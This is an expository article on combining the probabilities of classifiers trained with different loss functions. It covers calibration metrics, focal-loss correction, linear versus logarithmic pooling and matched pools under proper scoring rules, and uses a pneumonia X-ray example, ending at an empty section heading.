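# Combining the probabilities of models trained under different loss functions

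## Probabilities, losses, calibration and the three ways to pool

A probabilistic classifier is a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer for a given case. The answers might be pneumonia or no pneumonia on an X-ray, a hundred kinds of object in a photograph, or the possible next words of a sentence. Two classifiers built for the same job often disagree. For example, one might give an X-ray a 0.9 probability of showing pneumonia and the other 0.6, when the clinic needs one number. Statisticians call combining several probabilities into one *pooling*, and the result a *pool*. The models that go into a pool are its *members*.

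The average of 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.75, which is a reasonable answer. Two other standard rules give about 0.79 and about 0.88. The difference matters to a clinic that treats immediately above 0.85, but not to one that treats everyone above 0.5. Every classifier learns by minimising a *loss function*, a formula that scores each prediction (lower is better). If the two models minimised different loss functions, part of their disagreement may have little to do with the X-ray.

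### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one unbounded score per class, called a *logit*. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the logit of class k and K is the number of classes. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, the single difference equals the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or log-odds of 2.20, and a probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.41.

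Language models fit the same description, with the preceding text as the input and the vocabulary entries as the classes (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

### What a loss function does

During training, an algorithm runs labelled examples through the network, computes the loss on each, and adjusts the network's weights so that the average loss falls. The most common choice is *cross-entropy*, which looks only at the probability p_y of the class that turned out to be true:

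cross-entropy = −ln(p_y)

The *Brier score*, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, adds up squared errors over all the classes, with y_j equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier score = Σ_j (p_j − y_j)²

(For yes/no questions the sum has two equal terms, and many authors keep only one of them, (p − y)². The yes/no figures below do the same.)

If the X-ray does show pneumonia, the forecast of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.11 and a Brier score of 0.01. If it doesn't, they are 2.30 and 0.81. Cross-entropy has no upper limit. A forecast of 0.999 that turns out wrong gets a cross-entropy of 6.9, but a Brier score of just under 1.

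Both losses are *strictly proper*, which means that a model can reach the lowest expected loss only by giving the true probabilities. Suppose that 70% of X-rays like this one show pneumonia. The expected losses are then:

| Probability given | Expected Brier score | Expected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The two columns agree on the best answer and disagree about the mistakes. On the Brier score, 0.5 and 0.9 are equally bad, while on cross-entropy the overconfident 0.9 is clearly worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, make the general point: strictly proper scores share a minimum, but they have different effects on a model fitted to a finite sample, and they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Real classifiers are all imperfect and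 learn from finite samples, so two networks with the same architecture and the same data, one trained on each loss, can easily give different probabilities for one X-ray. (Some popular losses, such as focal loss, which gives easy cases less weight, are not strictly proper in the first place.)

### Calibration and its measures

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, where confidence is the probability of the class that the model ranks highest. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave machine learning its usual version of this definition and popularised two ways of checking it.

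A *reliability diagram* sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for two image networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. An old 5-layer network stayed close to the diagonal, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but far too confident. The diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions.

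*Expected calibration error* (ECE) squeezes the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) works through an example with nine predictions and five equal bins. The three most confident predictions (0.83, 0.85 and 0.92) average 0.87, but only two of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.20. The other two occupied bins have gaps of about 0.06 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps weighted by each bin's share of the predictions, which is 3/9 for the most confident bin, and it comes to 0.104.

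With ten bins for the same nine predictions, the ECE rises to 0.176, mainly because the wrong prediction at 0.92 is alone in its bin. One prediction has a confidence of exactly 0.70, on the edge between two bins. Putting it in the upper bin instead of the lower one raises the ECE to 0.236.

ECE still depends on the choice of bins when there are far more than nine predictions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that too few bins hide real miscalibration, while too many add noise that looks like miscalibration. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of the language model GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that the relationship between ECE and predictive quality can reverse between 5 bins and 2,000. So it makes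 little sense to compare ECEs from different studies unless they used the same bins, and small differences within a study deserve some suspicion too.

ECE also depends only on the top class. It does not distinguish two models that both give "no creature" 0.7 but split the remaining 0.3 between "person" and "animal" in opposite ways. This is a drawback when evaluating pooling, which changes every entry of the distribution.

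### A calibrated model can be useless

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs. Of Pavlovic's ten pictures, seven show a cat, two a dog and one a toad. A model that answers "cat, 0.7" for every picture has an ECE of exactly 0. Similarly, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of rain every day in Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

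What these forecasts lack is *sharpness*, meaning probabilities that move away from the base rate when the case calls for it. Forecasters have a maxim for this, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) cites as the consensus of the field: be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Proper scores reward both qualities at once. Guo and colleagues had ECE as their main metric, whereas Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, argues for splitting the Brier score into its parts:

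Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Discrimination is how much a model lowers its Brier score by telling cases apart, and uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always gives the class frequencies. If the cat model gives every picture the class frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its Brier score is 0.46, all of it uncertainty. A model that always puts probability 1 on the right animal scores 0, yet both models have an ECE of 0.

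This also happens with real classifiers. Resin separately recalibrated the predictions of seven image classifiers, some trained with the Brier score and some with focal loss, without pooling them. The method was histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten classes, this cut the average miscalibration term to about a seventh of its original value when the class probabilities were left unnormalised. But accuracy, which the calibration error does not measure, fell from 95.1% to 89.0%, more than doubling the number of mistakes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

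The other overall measure in common use is *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), which is the same as cross-entropy and is usually computed on cases that the model did not train on. A model's NLL can get worse while it picks the right class more often. Guo and colleagues observed a network whose test error fell from 29% to 27% during a stretch of training in which its test NLL got worse.

### The three pools

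The *linear pool* is a weighted average of the members' probabilities. With p_i(k) for the probability that member i gives class k, and weights w_i that sum to 1:

linear pool(k) = Σ_i w_i p_i(k)

With equal weights, 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.75.

The *logarithmic pool* multiplies where the linear pool adds. It takes a weighted geometric mean for each class and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

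logarithmic pool(k) = Π_i p_i(k)^(w_i) / Σ_j Π_i p_i(j)^(w_i)

With two classes, the logarithmic pool is easily computed from the odds. The product of 9 and 1.5 is 13.5, its square root is 3.67, and converting back to a probability gives 3.67 / 4.67, or about 0.79. Averaging the members' logits and applying softmax gives the same result, because a log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, therefore describe the choice between the linear and logarithmic pools as one between averaging probabilities and averaging logits. They liken the linear pool to a logical OR and the logarithmic pool to a logical AND.

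The logarithmic pool's AND-like behavior is visible when one member is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), members that give 0.001 and 0.5 have a linear pool of 0.25 but a logarithmic pool of only 0.03. If any member gives a class a probability of exactly 0, the logarithmic pool does too. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the member's certainty is justified. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that, if the members start from a common prior, log-odds measure the strength of each member's evidence, and the logarithmic pool is the probability that evidence of average strength would support.

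*Extremizing* is a further step, applied to a pool that already exists. It usually multiplies the pool's log-odds by a factor γ above 1:

log-odds after extremizing = γ × log-odds of the pool

The logarithmic pool of the two X-ray probabilities has log-odds of 1.30, and multiplying that by 1.5 gives 1.95, a probability of about 0.88. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, write the same operation as p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a) and apply it to the plain average, where a factor of 1.5 takes 0.75 to 0.84. So "extremized by 1.5" is an incomplete description unless it names the pool. Baron and colleagues' intuition for extremizing is that if several forecasters all say 0.6 based on different information, someone who knew all of it could be much more confident.

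The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration. In practice it has to be estimated from data, and Baron and colleagues found cases where the best value was below 1. With two members, a factor of 2 is the same as multiplying their odds, which gives 0.93 for the X-ray. According to Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, that is the correct answer when both members are calibrated, start from a prior of one half, and have independent evidence given the outcome. Two classifiers trained on the same X-rays are unlikely to meet the last condition.

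| Rule | Pooled probability | NLL if pneumonia | NLL if no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.79 | 0.24 | 1.54 |
| Logarithmic pool, log-odds × 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.08 |

Raising the probability from 0.79 to 0.88 lowers the average NLL only if cases like this one turn out to be pneumonia more than about 83% of the time. Accuracy can't show whether they do, because all three rules lead to the same diagnosis.

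Multiplying log-odds by a factor above 1 makes a probability more extreme relative to one half, which may be the wrong reference point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, measure from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, where the base rate of rain is 10%, a 30% forecast is already well above the base rate. Multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 lowers it to 22%, closer to the base rate, while multiplying its distance from the base rate's log-odds by 1.5 raises it to about 46%.

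*Temperature scaling* multiplies all of a model's logits by one number fitted on held-out data (equivalently, it divides them by a "temperature"). For two classes, this is the same operation as extremizing about one half. Mattei and Loureiro show that it works equally well from log-probabilities when the logits are unavailable, and that it never changes which class is most probable. Unlike extremizing, though, it is usually used to make a single overconfident network less confident, with a factor below 1.

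### Why anyone mixes losses

One reason to combine models trained differently is that they may make different mistakes. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers and found that the more two models' training differed, the less their errors coincided. A standard network with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, and a very differently trained one with 75.5% reached 83.4% together. This is weak evidence about losses, because the second model had also learned from a different dataset, and only two of the 82 models were in the category that changed the training objective while keeping the data. The comparison was also about accuracy rather than calibration, and the models needed temperature scaling first to get the most out of the ensemble. Some methods deliberately vary the loss within one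 model, such as Multi-Head Multi-Loss, listed in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, in which several output layers share one network and each has its own loss.

The other reason to pool is to reuse existing models. Laboratories and companies accumulate them, often trained with whichever loss was popular that year, and pooling two takes far less compute than training a third. Even a weaker model can help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.9% to 84.9% by adding a 75.5% model to the pool. The probabilities need more care than the accuracy, because even a pool of calibrated members can be miscalibrated, as Wu and Gales (2021) proved in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*.

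The evidence on how to pool models trained under different losses comes from theorems, controlled experiments on classifiers, work on language models and on distillation (training one model to reproduce the probabilities of others), and forecasts scored against real events. Much of it comes from pools whose models were all trained with the same loss, so applying it to mixed losses requires extrapolation.

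## What a model reports under each loss

Let η (eta) be the true probability that an X-ray like the clinic's shows pneumonia, and q the probability that a model gives. For a strictly proper loss, the expected loss is lowest only at q = η. With cross-entropy, the expected loss on such an X-ray is

−η ln q − (1 − η) ln(1 − q)

Its slope in q is (1 − η)/(1 − q) − η/q, which is zero only at q = η. The Brier score is easier still, because its expected value rearranges into

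(q − η)² + η(1 − η)

and only the first term depends on the model. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training on either loss would lead to the same probabilities.

Real networks don't match the true probability η exactly, and the two losses penalize the error differently. Predicting 0.90 when η is 0.99 and predicting 0.50 when η is 0.59 are both errors of 0.09. Each adds 0.0081 to the expected Brier score. Under cross-entropy, the first adds 0.071 and the second adds 0.016, so if a network cannot get both right, training with cross-entropy will prioritize the near-certain case.

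The losses also produce different gradients on the logits during training. Suppose a network gives 0.999 to pneumonia and the label is "no pneumonia". The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the logit is then 0.999, close to its maximum of 1, while the slope of the Brier score is about 0.002. The Brier score barely changes near its upper limit, so training on it mostly fails to correct confident predictions that disagree with the label. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also leaves the network's real mistakes in place.

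When some training labels are wrong, a loss that is not proper can give better-calibrated probabilities than a proper one. In *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification*, Sarkar (2026) trained small networks on about 1,080 images of handwritten digits, with 40% of the labels replaced by random wrong ones, and tested them on correct labels. Cross-entropy gave 91.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.391, and a class-weighted relative of the Brier score gave 92.1% and 0.350. Mean absolute error gave 92.6% and 0.028, although it is not proper (its expected value is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely class). With only five runs per loss, the accuracy differences mean little, but the ECE differences are far larger than the variation between runs.

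At 91.5% accuracy, an ECE of 0.391 must come mostly from underconfidence. This is probably because a proper loss trains the network to estimate the probability of the *training* label, which was right only 60% of the time here. Training with mean absolute error does not lower the network's confidence to reflect the wrong labels, and this happened to suit a test with clean labels.

### When a proper loss gives calibrated probabilities

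Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimising a proper loss does not always yield a calibrated model, contrary to a common belief, and they identify what else is required.

Their counterexample is logistic regression, a two-class model whose log-odds must be a straight-line function of the input. Half the cases are positive, with an input x spread evenly between −1 and 3, and half are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-curve to these steps. The best curve under cross-entropy gives 0.70 at about x = 0.58, where only half the cases are positive.

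The missing condition concerns *post-processing*, which means applying a function to each of the model's outputs. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing can lower its expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. If half of the cases that get 0.70 are positive, changing 0.70 to 0.50 on all of them lowers the loss, but if 70% are positive, no other number gives a lower loss. Błasiok and colleagues also prove an approximate version for smooth post-processing functions: if they can lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error is small. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends this result from two classes to many.

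A deep network can usually imitate a simple post-processing function with a few extra layers, so such post-processing should not lower a well-trained network's loss any further. This has to hold on new cases, but training minimises the loss only on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why the image classifiers of the 2010s, which memorised small datasets, were so overconfident, while later models trained on huge datasets are often calibrated without any adjustment.

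### The focal loss and its correction

Focal loss gives easy cases less weight by multiplying the cross-entropy of the true class by (1 − q)^γ. When γ = 0, it is the same as cross-entropy. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is not strictly proper for any larger γ and explains what the outputs mean in that case.

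For two classes, the expected focal loss is

−η (1 − q)^γ ln q − (1 − η) q^γ ln(1 − q)

To shorten the algebra, define

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ (1 − v)^(γ−1) v ln v

Differentiating and setting the slope to zero then gives

η φ(q) / q = (1 − η) φ(1 − q) / (1 − q)

With h(v) = v / φ(v), this rearranges into a formula for the true probability:

η = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q))

With γ = 2 and an output of 0.70, φ(0.70) = 0.240 and φ(0.30) = 0.996, so h(0.70) = 2.919 and h(0.30) = 0.301. The true probability is 2.919 / 3.220, or about 0.906. A model that has fully minimised this focal loss therefore gives 0.70 to X-rays of which about 91 in 100 show pneumonia. With two classes, the output is always closer to one half than the true probability is, except at 0, one half and 1, where the output is correct.

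Pooling this model with one trained on cross-entropy, which gives the same X-ray 0.906, yields 0.80 with a linear pool and 0.83 with a logarithmic pool. Both models' outputs correspond to a probability of 0.906, but neither pool returns it, and the clinic, which treats above 0.85, would not treat the patient. If the clinic first corrects the focal model's output to 0.906, both pools give 0.906.

The correction closely resembles temperature scaling. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) proves that for two classes it always lies between the results of multiplying the log-odds by γ + 1 and by γ + 1 − ln(γ + 1)/2. For γ = 2, those factors are 3 and 2.45. The best single factor is close to 0.95γ + 0.85, which is 2.75 for γ = 2 and turns 0.70 into 0.911, while the exact correction gives 0.906.

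In the example, the logarithmic pool's log-odds are too small by a factor of between 1.42 and 1.5 for every X-ray, so extremizing by about 1.46 would correct them. No single factor works for the linear pool, which needs 1.6 for this X-ray and about 2.1 for one with a true probability of 0.999.

With more than two classes, Charoenphakdee and colleagues' formula keeps its form:

η_k = h(q_k) / (h(q_1) + … + h(q_K))

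Correcting a focal model's outputs never changes which class ranks highest, but it needs the whole distribution, because the same top output can correspond to different true probabilities. With γ = 2, outputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 correspond to true probabilities of 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13, whereas outputs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 already equal the true probabilities. A single temperature is not enough either. Komisarenko and Kull found that with three or four classes, the closest temperature scaling can be off by up to 8 percentage points at large γ.

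The bias can also change direction. A top output above 0.5 is always too low, but with many classes, a low top output can be too high. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (Shah, Cardone and Dytso, 2026) shows that focal loss lowers large probabilities, raises mid-range ones and, when classes are very unequal, can lower the smallest ones further. This last effect, which cannot happen with two classes, is a problem because people choose focal loss to help rare classes.

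A function that maps a model's outputs to true probabilities is called a *link*, and the theory of losses that become proper once a link is attached goes back at least to *Composite Binary Losses* (2009). Bao and Charoenphakdee (2025), in *Calm Composite Losses*, found that several other losses in use are also improper but can be repaired with a link. Adding a proper loss to an improper one shrinks the bias without removing it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) states that adding a scaled Brier score makes focal loss strictly proper, but at q = η the expected Brier score is flat and the expected focal loss still slopes, so their sum is lowest at some other q.

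### Label smoothing, hinge and Dice

*Label smoothing* keeps cross-entropy but softens the labels. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives the usual form, in which the true class gets 1 − λ plus its share of λ spread evenly over all K classes, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1. Cross-entropy is still proper, so the model learns the softened probabilities:

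q_k = (1 − λ) η_k + λ/K

Solving for η_k undoes the smoothing. With λ = 0.1 and two classes, the X-ray with a true probability of 0.906 gets an output probability of 0.865, and no X-ray should get more than 0.95. This distortion is much smaller than that of focal loss with γ = 2, and the correction is linear.

A model trained with the *hinge loss*, such as a support vector machine, outputs a score rather than a probability. The ideal score is +1 if the positive class is more likely than not and −1 otherwise, so cases with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score, and no formula can recover the probabilities from it. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use the hinge loss as their example of a loss for which no correction exists. In practice the scores do vary, and the standard remedy is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to outcomes on held-out data. The curve is an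 empirical estimate, and its quality is limited by how well the scores rank the cases.

The *Dice loss* is common in software that outlines tumours or organs on scans. It is 1 minus the overlap between the predicted region and the true one, where the overlap is twice the total probability on the true pixels, divided by the sum of the total probability on all pixels and the number of true pixels. On a large image, the expected overlap is close to a ratio of two linear functions of the outputs, which is highest when each output is 0 or 1. The best output for a pixel is therefore 1 if its true probability passes a cut-off that depends on the rest of the image, and 0 otherwise. Outputs from a Dice-trained model are better thought of as votes than as probabilities, and a logarithmic pool is especially vulnerable to them because it is sensitive to values near 0.

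### What trained networks do

Everything above describes models that have reached the lowest expected loss. Several recent studies trained the same network under different losses and measured each model's accuracy and calibration, without combining the models' probabilities. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over three runs of each network. The table gives ECE in percentage points, computed with 15 bins, and accuracy in brackets. ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet are standard image networks, and Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

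| Data and network | Cross-entropy | Brier score | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.4 (95.1%) | 4.3 (94.3%) | 1.3 (95.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 18.1 (77.2%) | 7.9 (72.5%) | 5.5 (77.7%) |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 14.8 (79.5%) | 7.7 (78.7%) | 2.7 (80.4%) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 14.9 (49.9%) | 7.8 (27.7%) | 2.2 (52.0%) |

The improper loss has the best calibration in every row. The Brier score has poor accuracy when there are many classes, plausibly because its gradients are small at the start of training. When a network gives each of 200 classes a probability of 1/200, the Brier score's gradient with respect to the correct class's logit is a hundredth the size of cross-entropy's.

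Temperature scaling removes most of the calibration gap between cross-entropy and focal loss. For ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 18.1 to 3.1 with cross-entropy and from 5.5 to 2.6 with focal loss. On the full ImageNet, cross-entropy had a higher ECE than focal loss before scaling (3.7 against 3.3) and a lower one after (2.3 against 2.5).

A second comparison, in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), used the same variant of focal loss, in which γ is 5 while the true class has a probability below 0.2 and 3 otherwise, but had different results. On CIFAR-100, focal loss again had a lower ECE than cross-entropy for three of the four networks. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was higher for all four, for example 5.7 against 2.0 for a Wide ResNet. The largest gap was on Tiny ImageNet, where Swin-Tiny, an image transformer pretrained on a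 larger dataset, had an ECE of 7.7 with focal loss and 1.6 with cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues describe the focal networks as overconfident, but the temperatures they fitted to them were all between 0.7 and 0.9, which means that the networks were underconfident.

Even with cross-entropy, the two studies report different calibration errors for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with an ECE of 18.1 in one and 7.2 in the other. Different bins can hardly explain the gap, because ECE is about the same for any choice of bins when a network is overconfident throughout. The training recipe evidently mattered at least as much as the loss, so knowing that a member was trained with cross-entropy is little help in judging how much to trust its probability of 0.9.

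Studies outside these benchmarks are also inconclusive. *On Impact of Loss Function on the Performance of Neural Networks* (2026) trained three melanoma-detection networks with focal loss and with two losses that adjust for class frequencies, and found no strong trend. Focal loss kept ECE fairly low on all three networks, at 0.014 and 0.023 on two of them. On those two, a logit-adjusted loss found more of the melanomas but had a higher ECE. When the loss is used only to recalibrate a trained model, *h-calibration* (2025) found no consistent winner between cross-entropy and the Brier score.

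### Why an improper loss can improve calibration

Komisarenko and Kull explain the success of focal loss by splitting it into a proper loss and a fixed extra layer. Training with focal loss is equivalent to training with that proper loss on the output of the extra layer, which applies the correction formula and so raises confidence. Users read the probabilities before this layer, so the probabilities they see are underconfident on the training data. In their example, a group of 100 identical training cases has 80 positives. The model learns to predict 0.80 for this group under a proper loss, and a little over 0.62 under focal loss with γ = 2.

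A large network that has memorised its training set is overconfident on new cases. Focal loss makes a network underconfident, so the two errors may cancel. In a rough calculation, Komisarenko and Kull take a typical overconfident network to need a temperature of 2 to 2.5, and the hidden layer of focal loss to act like a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5. The product is about 1, meaning no adjustment is needed. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) describes the same effect in terms of entropy, with focal loss favouring more spread-out predictions and γ setting how much.

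If this account is right, the fitted temperature should fall steadily as γ rises, and it should pass 1 at a different γ for each dataset. Komisarenko and Kull's ResNet-50 networks behaved that way. These are the temperatures that gave the lowest ECE on held-out data:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 1 | Focal, γ = 3 | Focal, γ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.72 | 1.13 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
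| CIFAR-100 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1.40 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

A γ of 3 is already too high on CIFAR-10 but almost exactly right on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 95.0% with cross-entropy to 93.1% with γ = 7.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues had found the same balance by changing how much the network could memorise. On CIFAR-10, the γ with the lowest ECE was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer network and 2 for a 110-layer network. With only a tenth of the training images, the best γ for the 110-layer network rose to 3. Across 30 other datasets, cross-entropy was usually better calibrated than focal loss, as one would expect when there is little overconfidence for focal loss to cancel.

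The correction formula is exact for a model that has minimised the expected focal loss. On an artificial three-class problem with known probabilities, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it brought the calibration error almost to zero, while temperature scaling left a large error. It also improved networks trained on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. But it made ordinary CIFAR-10 networks worse, because their overconfidence had already cancelled the bias that the formula removes.

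The same applies to the pooling example. If the focal model has memorised its training X-rays just enough to be calibrated on new ones, about 70% of the patients it scores at 0.70 have pneumonia, and raising the score to 0.906 would wrongly put the patient above the treatment threshold. Finding out which case applies requires a few hundred held-out X-rays as well as the loss function, to see whether about 70% or about 90% of those scored near 0.70 are pneumonia cases.

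## What theory says about the choice between averaging and multiplying

Suppose the clinic has checked both models on held-out X-rays and trusts their probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. It still has to choose between the linear pool's 0.75 and the logarithmic pool's 0.79. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows that the choice can follow from the score the clinic will use to judge the pooled forecast. Each strictly proper score has its own pooling rule, which doesn't depend on the models' training losses.

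### Matching the pool to the score

A proper scoring rule is a proper loss with the sign flipped, so that higher is better. Let s(p; j) be the score of forecast p when class j turns out to be true. A forecaster who believes p and reports it expects the score

G(p) = Σ_j p(j) s(p; j)

For a strictly proper score, G is a strictly convex (bowl-shaped) function. Let g be its gradient. With two classes, g is a single number, the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't, so it measures how much the forecaster has riding on the outcome. Neyman and Roughgarden's *quasi-arithmetic pool*, or *matched pool* for short, is the forecast p* that satisfies

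g(p*) = Σ_i w_i g(p_i)

In other words, the pool has as much riding on the outcome as the members have on average.

The Brier score in this form is 2p(j) − Σ_k p(k)², so G(p) = Σ_k p(k)², and its gradient for class k is 2p(k). The condition becomes 2p*(k) = Σ_i w_i 2p_i(k), which simplifies to the linear pool, p*(k) = Σ_i w_i p_i(k).

The logarithmic score is ln p(j), the negative of cross-entropy. Then G(p) = Σ_k p(k) ln p(k), with gradient ln p(k) + 1, and the condition becomes

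ln p*(k) = Σ_i w_i ln p_i(k) + constant

The constant is allowed because only differences between the components of g matter when probabilities sum to 1. Exponentiating both sides gives the logarithmic pool, which is the weighted geometric mean rescaled by the constant to sum to 1.

Other scores have their own matched pools. The spherical score divides p(j) by the square root of Σ_k p(k)², and its matched pool would give the clinic a probability of 0.725, which is lower than the result of either averaging or multiplying.

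A matched pool exists if the weighted mean of the members' g values is the g value of some forecast. This is true for two classes if the score is continuous, and for any number of classes if the score is Brier, logarithmic or spherical.

### The worst-case guarantee

The argument for matched pools compares them with picking one member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and using its forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matched pool beats this strategy's expected score by the same amount whichever class is true, and that every other forecast has a smaller worst-case gain. The matched pool's gain is zero only if all the members agree.

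The table shows how far each pool's loss falls below the average of the two members' losses for the clinic's X-ray. The Brier score is in its one-term form.

| Pool | Brier, pneumonia | Brier, no pneumonia | Cross-entropy, pneumonia | Cross-entropy, no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (0.75) | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.223 |
| Logarithmic (0.79) | 0.039 | −0.033 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

The linear pool's gain under the Brier score is the same whether or not the patient is healthy, and so is the logarithmic pool's gain under cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the linear pool also gains in both cases, but its smaller gain is less than a third of the logarithmic pool's. Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool does worse than a randomly chosen member if the patient is healthy.

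The proof uses the fact that every proper score has the form G(p) + g(p) · (δ_j − p), where δ_j is the forecast that puts probability 1 on class j. The true class therefore affects the score only through one component of g(p). If the pooled forecast p* is chosen so that g(p*) equals the weighted mean of the members' g values, these components cancel in the gain, which is the pool's score minus the members' weighted average score. The gain is then the same for every class. If some other forecast q had a worst-case gain at least as large, it would score at least as well as p* on every class. A forecaster who believed p* would then expect to score at least as well by reporting q, which contradicts strict properness.

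This guarantee compares the pool with a randomly chosen member in the worst case. It doesn't imply that p* has the best expected score, which depends on the true probability.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how much extra cross-entropy a forecaster should expect from reporting b when the true distribution is a:

KL(a, b) = Σ_k a(k) ln(a(k) / b(k))

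It isn't symmetric, and each pool minimises one direction of it. For a candidate pool q, the weighted average of KL(member, q) is a part that doesn't depend on q plus

−Σ_k [Σ_i w_i p_i(k)] ln q(k)

This is the expected cross-entropy of q when the true probabilities are those of the linear pool, so the linear pool minimises it.

In the other direction, let Z = Σ_k Π_i p_i(k)^(w_i), the sum that rescales the logarithmic pool. The weighted average of KL(q, member) then works out to

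KL(q, logarithmic pool) − ln Z

which is lowest when q is the logarithmic pool. For the X-ray, Z is 0.735 + 0.200 = 0.935, and −ln Z is 0.067. This is the same 0.067 as in the table, because the guaranteed gain always equals the average divergence from the matched pool to the members.

The two directions of KL divergence correspond to different assumptions about the members. If exactly one member is right, and each weight is the chance that its member is the right one, then the true probability of pneumonia is 0.75. The linear pool then has the lower expected cross-entropy, 0.562 against 0.566 for the logarithmic pool, even though the logarithmic pool is the one matched to cross-entropy. The logarithmic pool is the forecast that, if true, would make the members least wrong on average. Two networks that learned from the same X-rays are probably both somewhat wrong, so the KL results alone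 do not settle which pool to use.

### Vetoes, new evidence and merged classes

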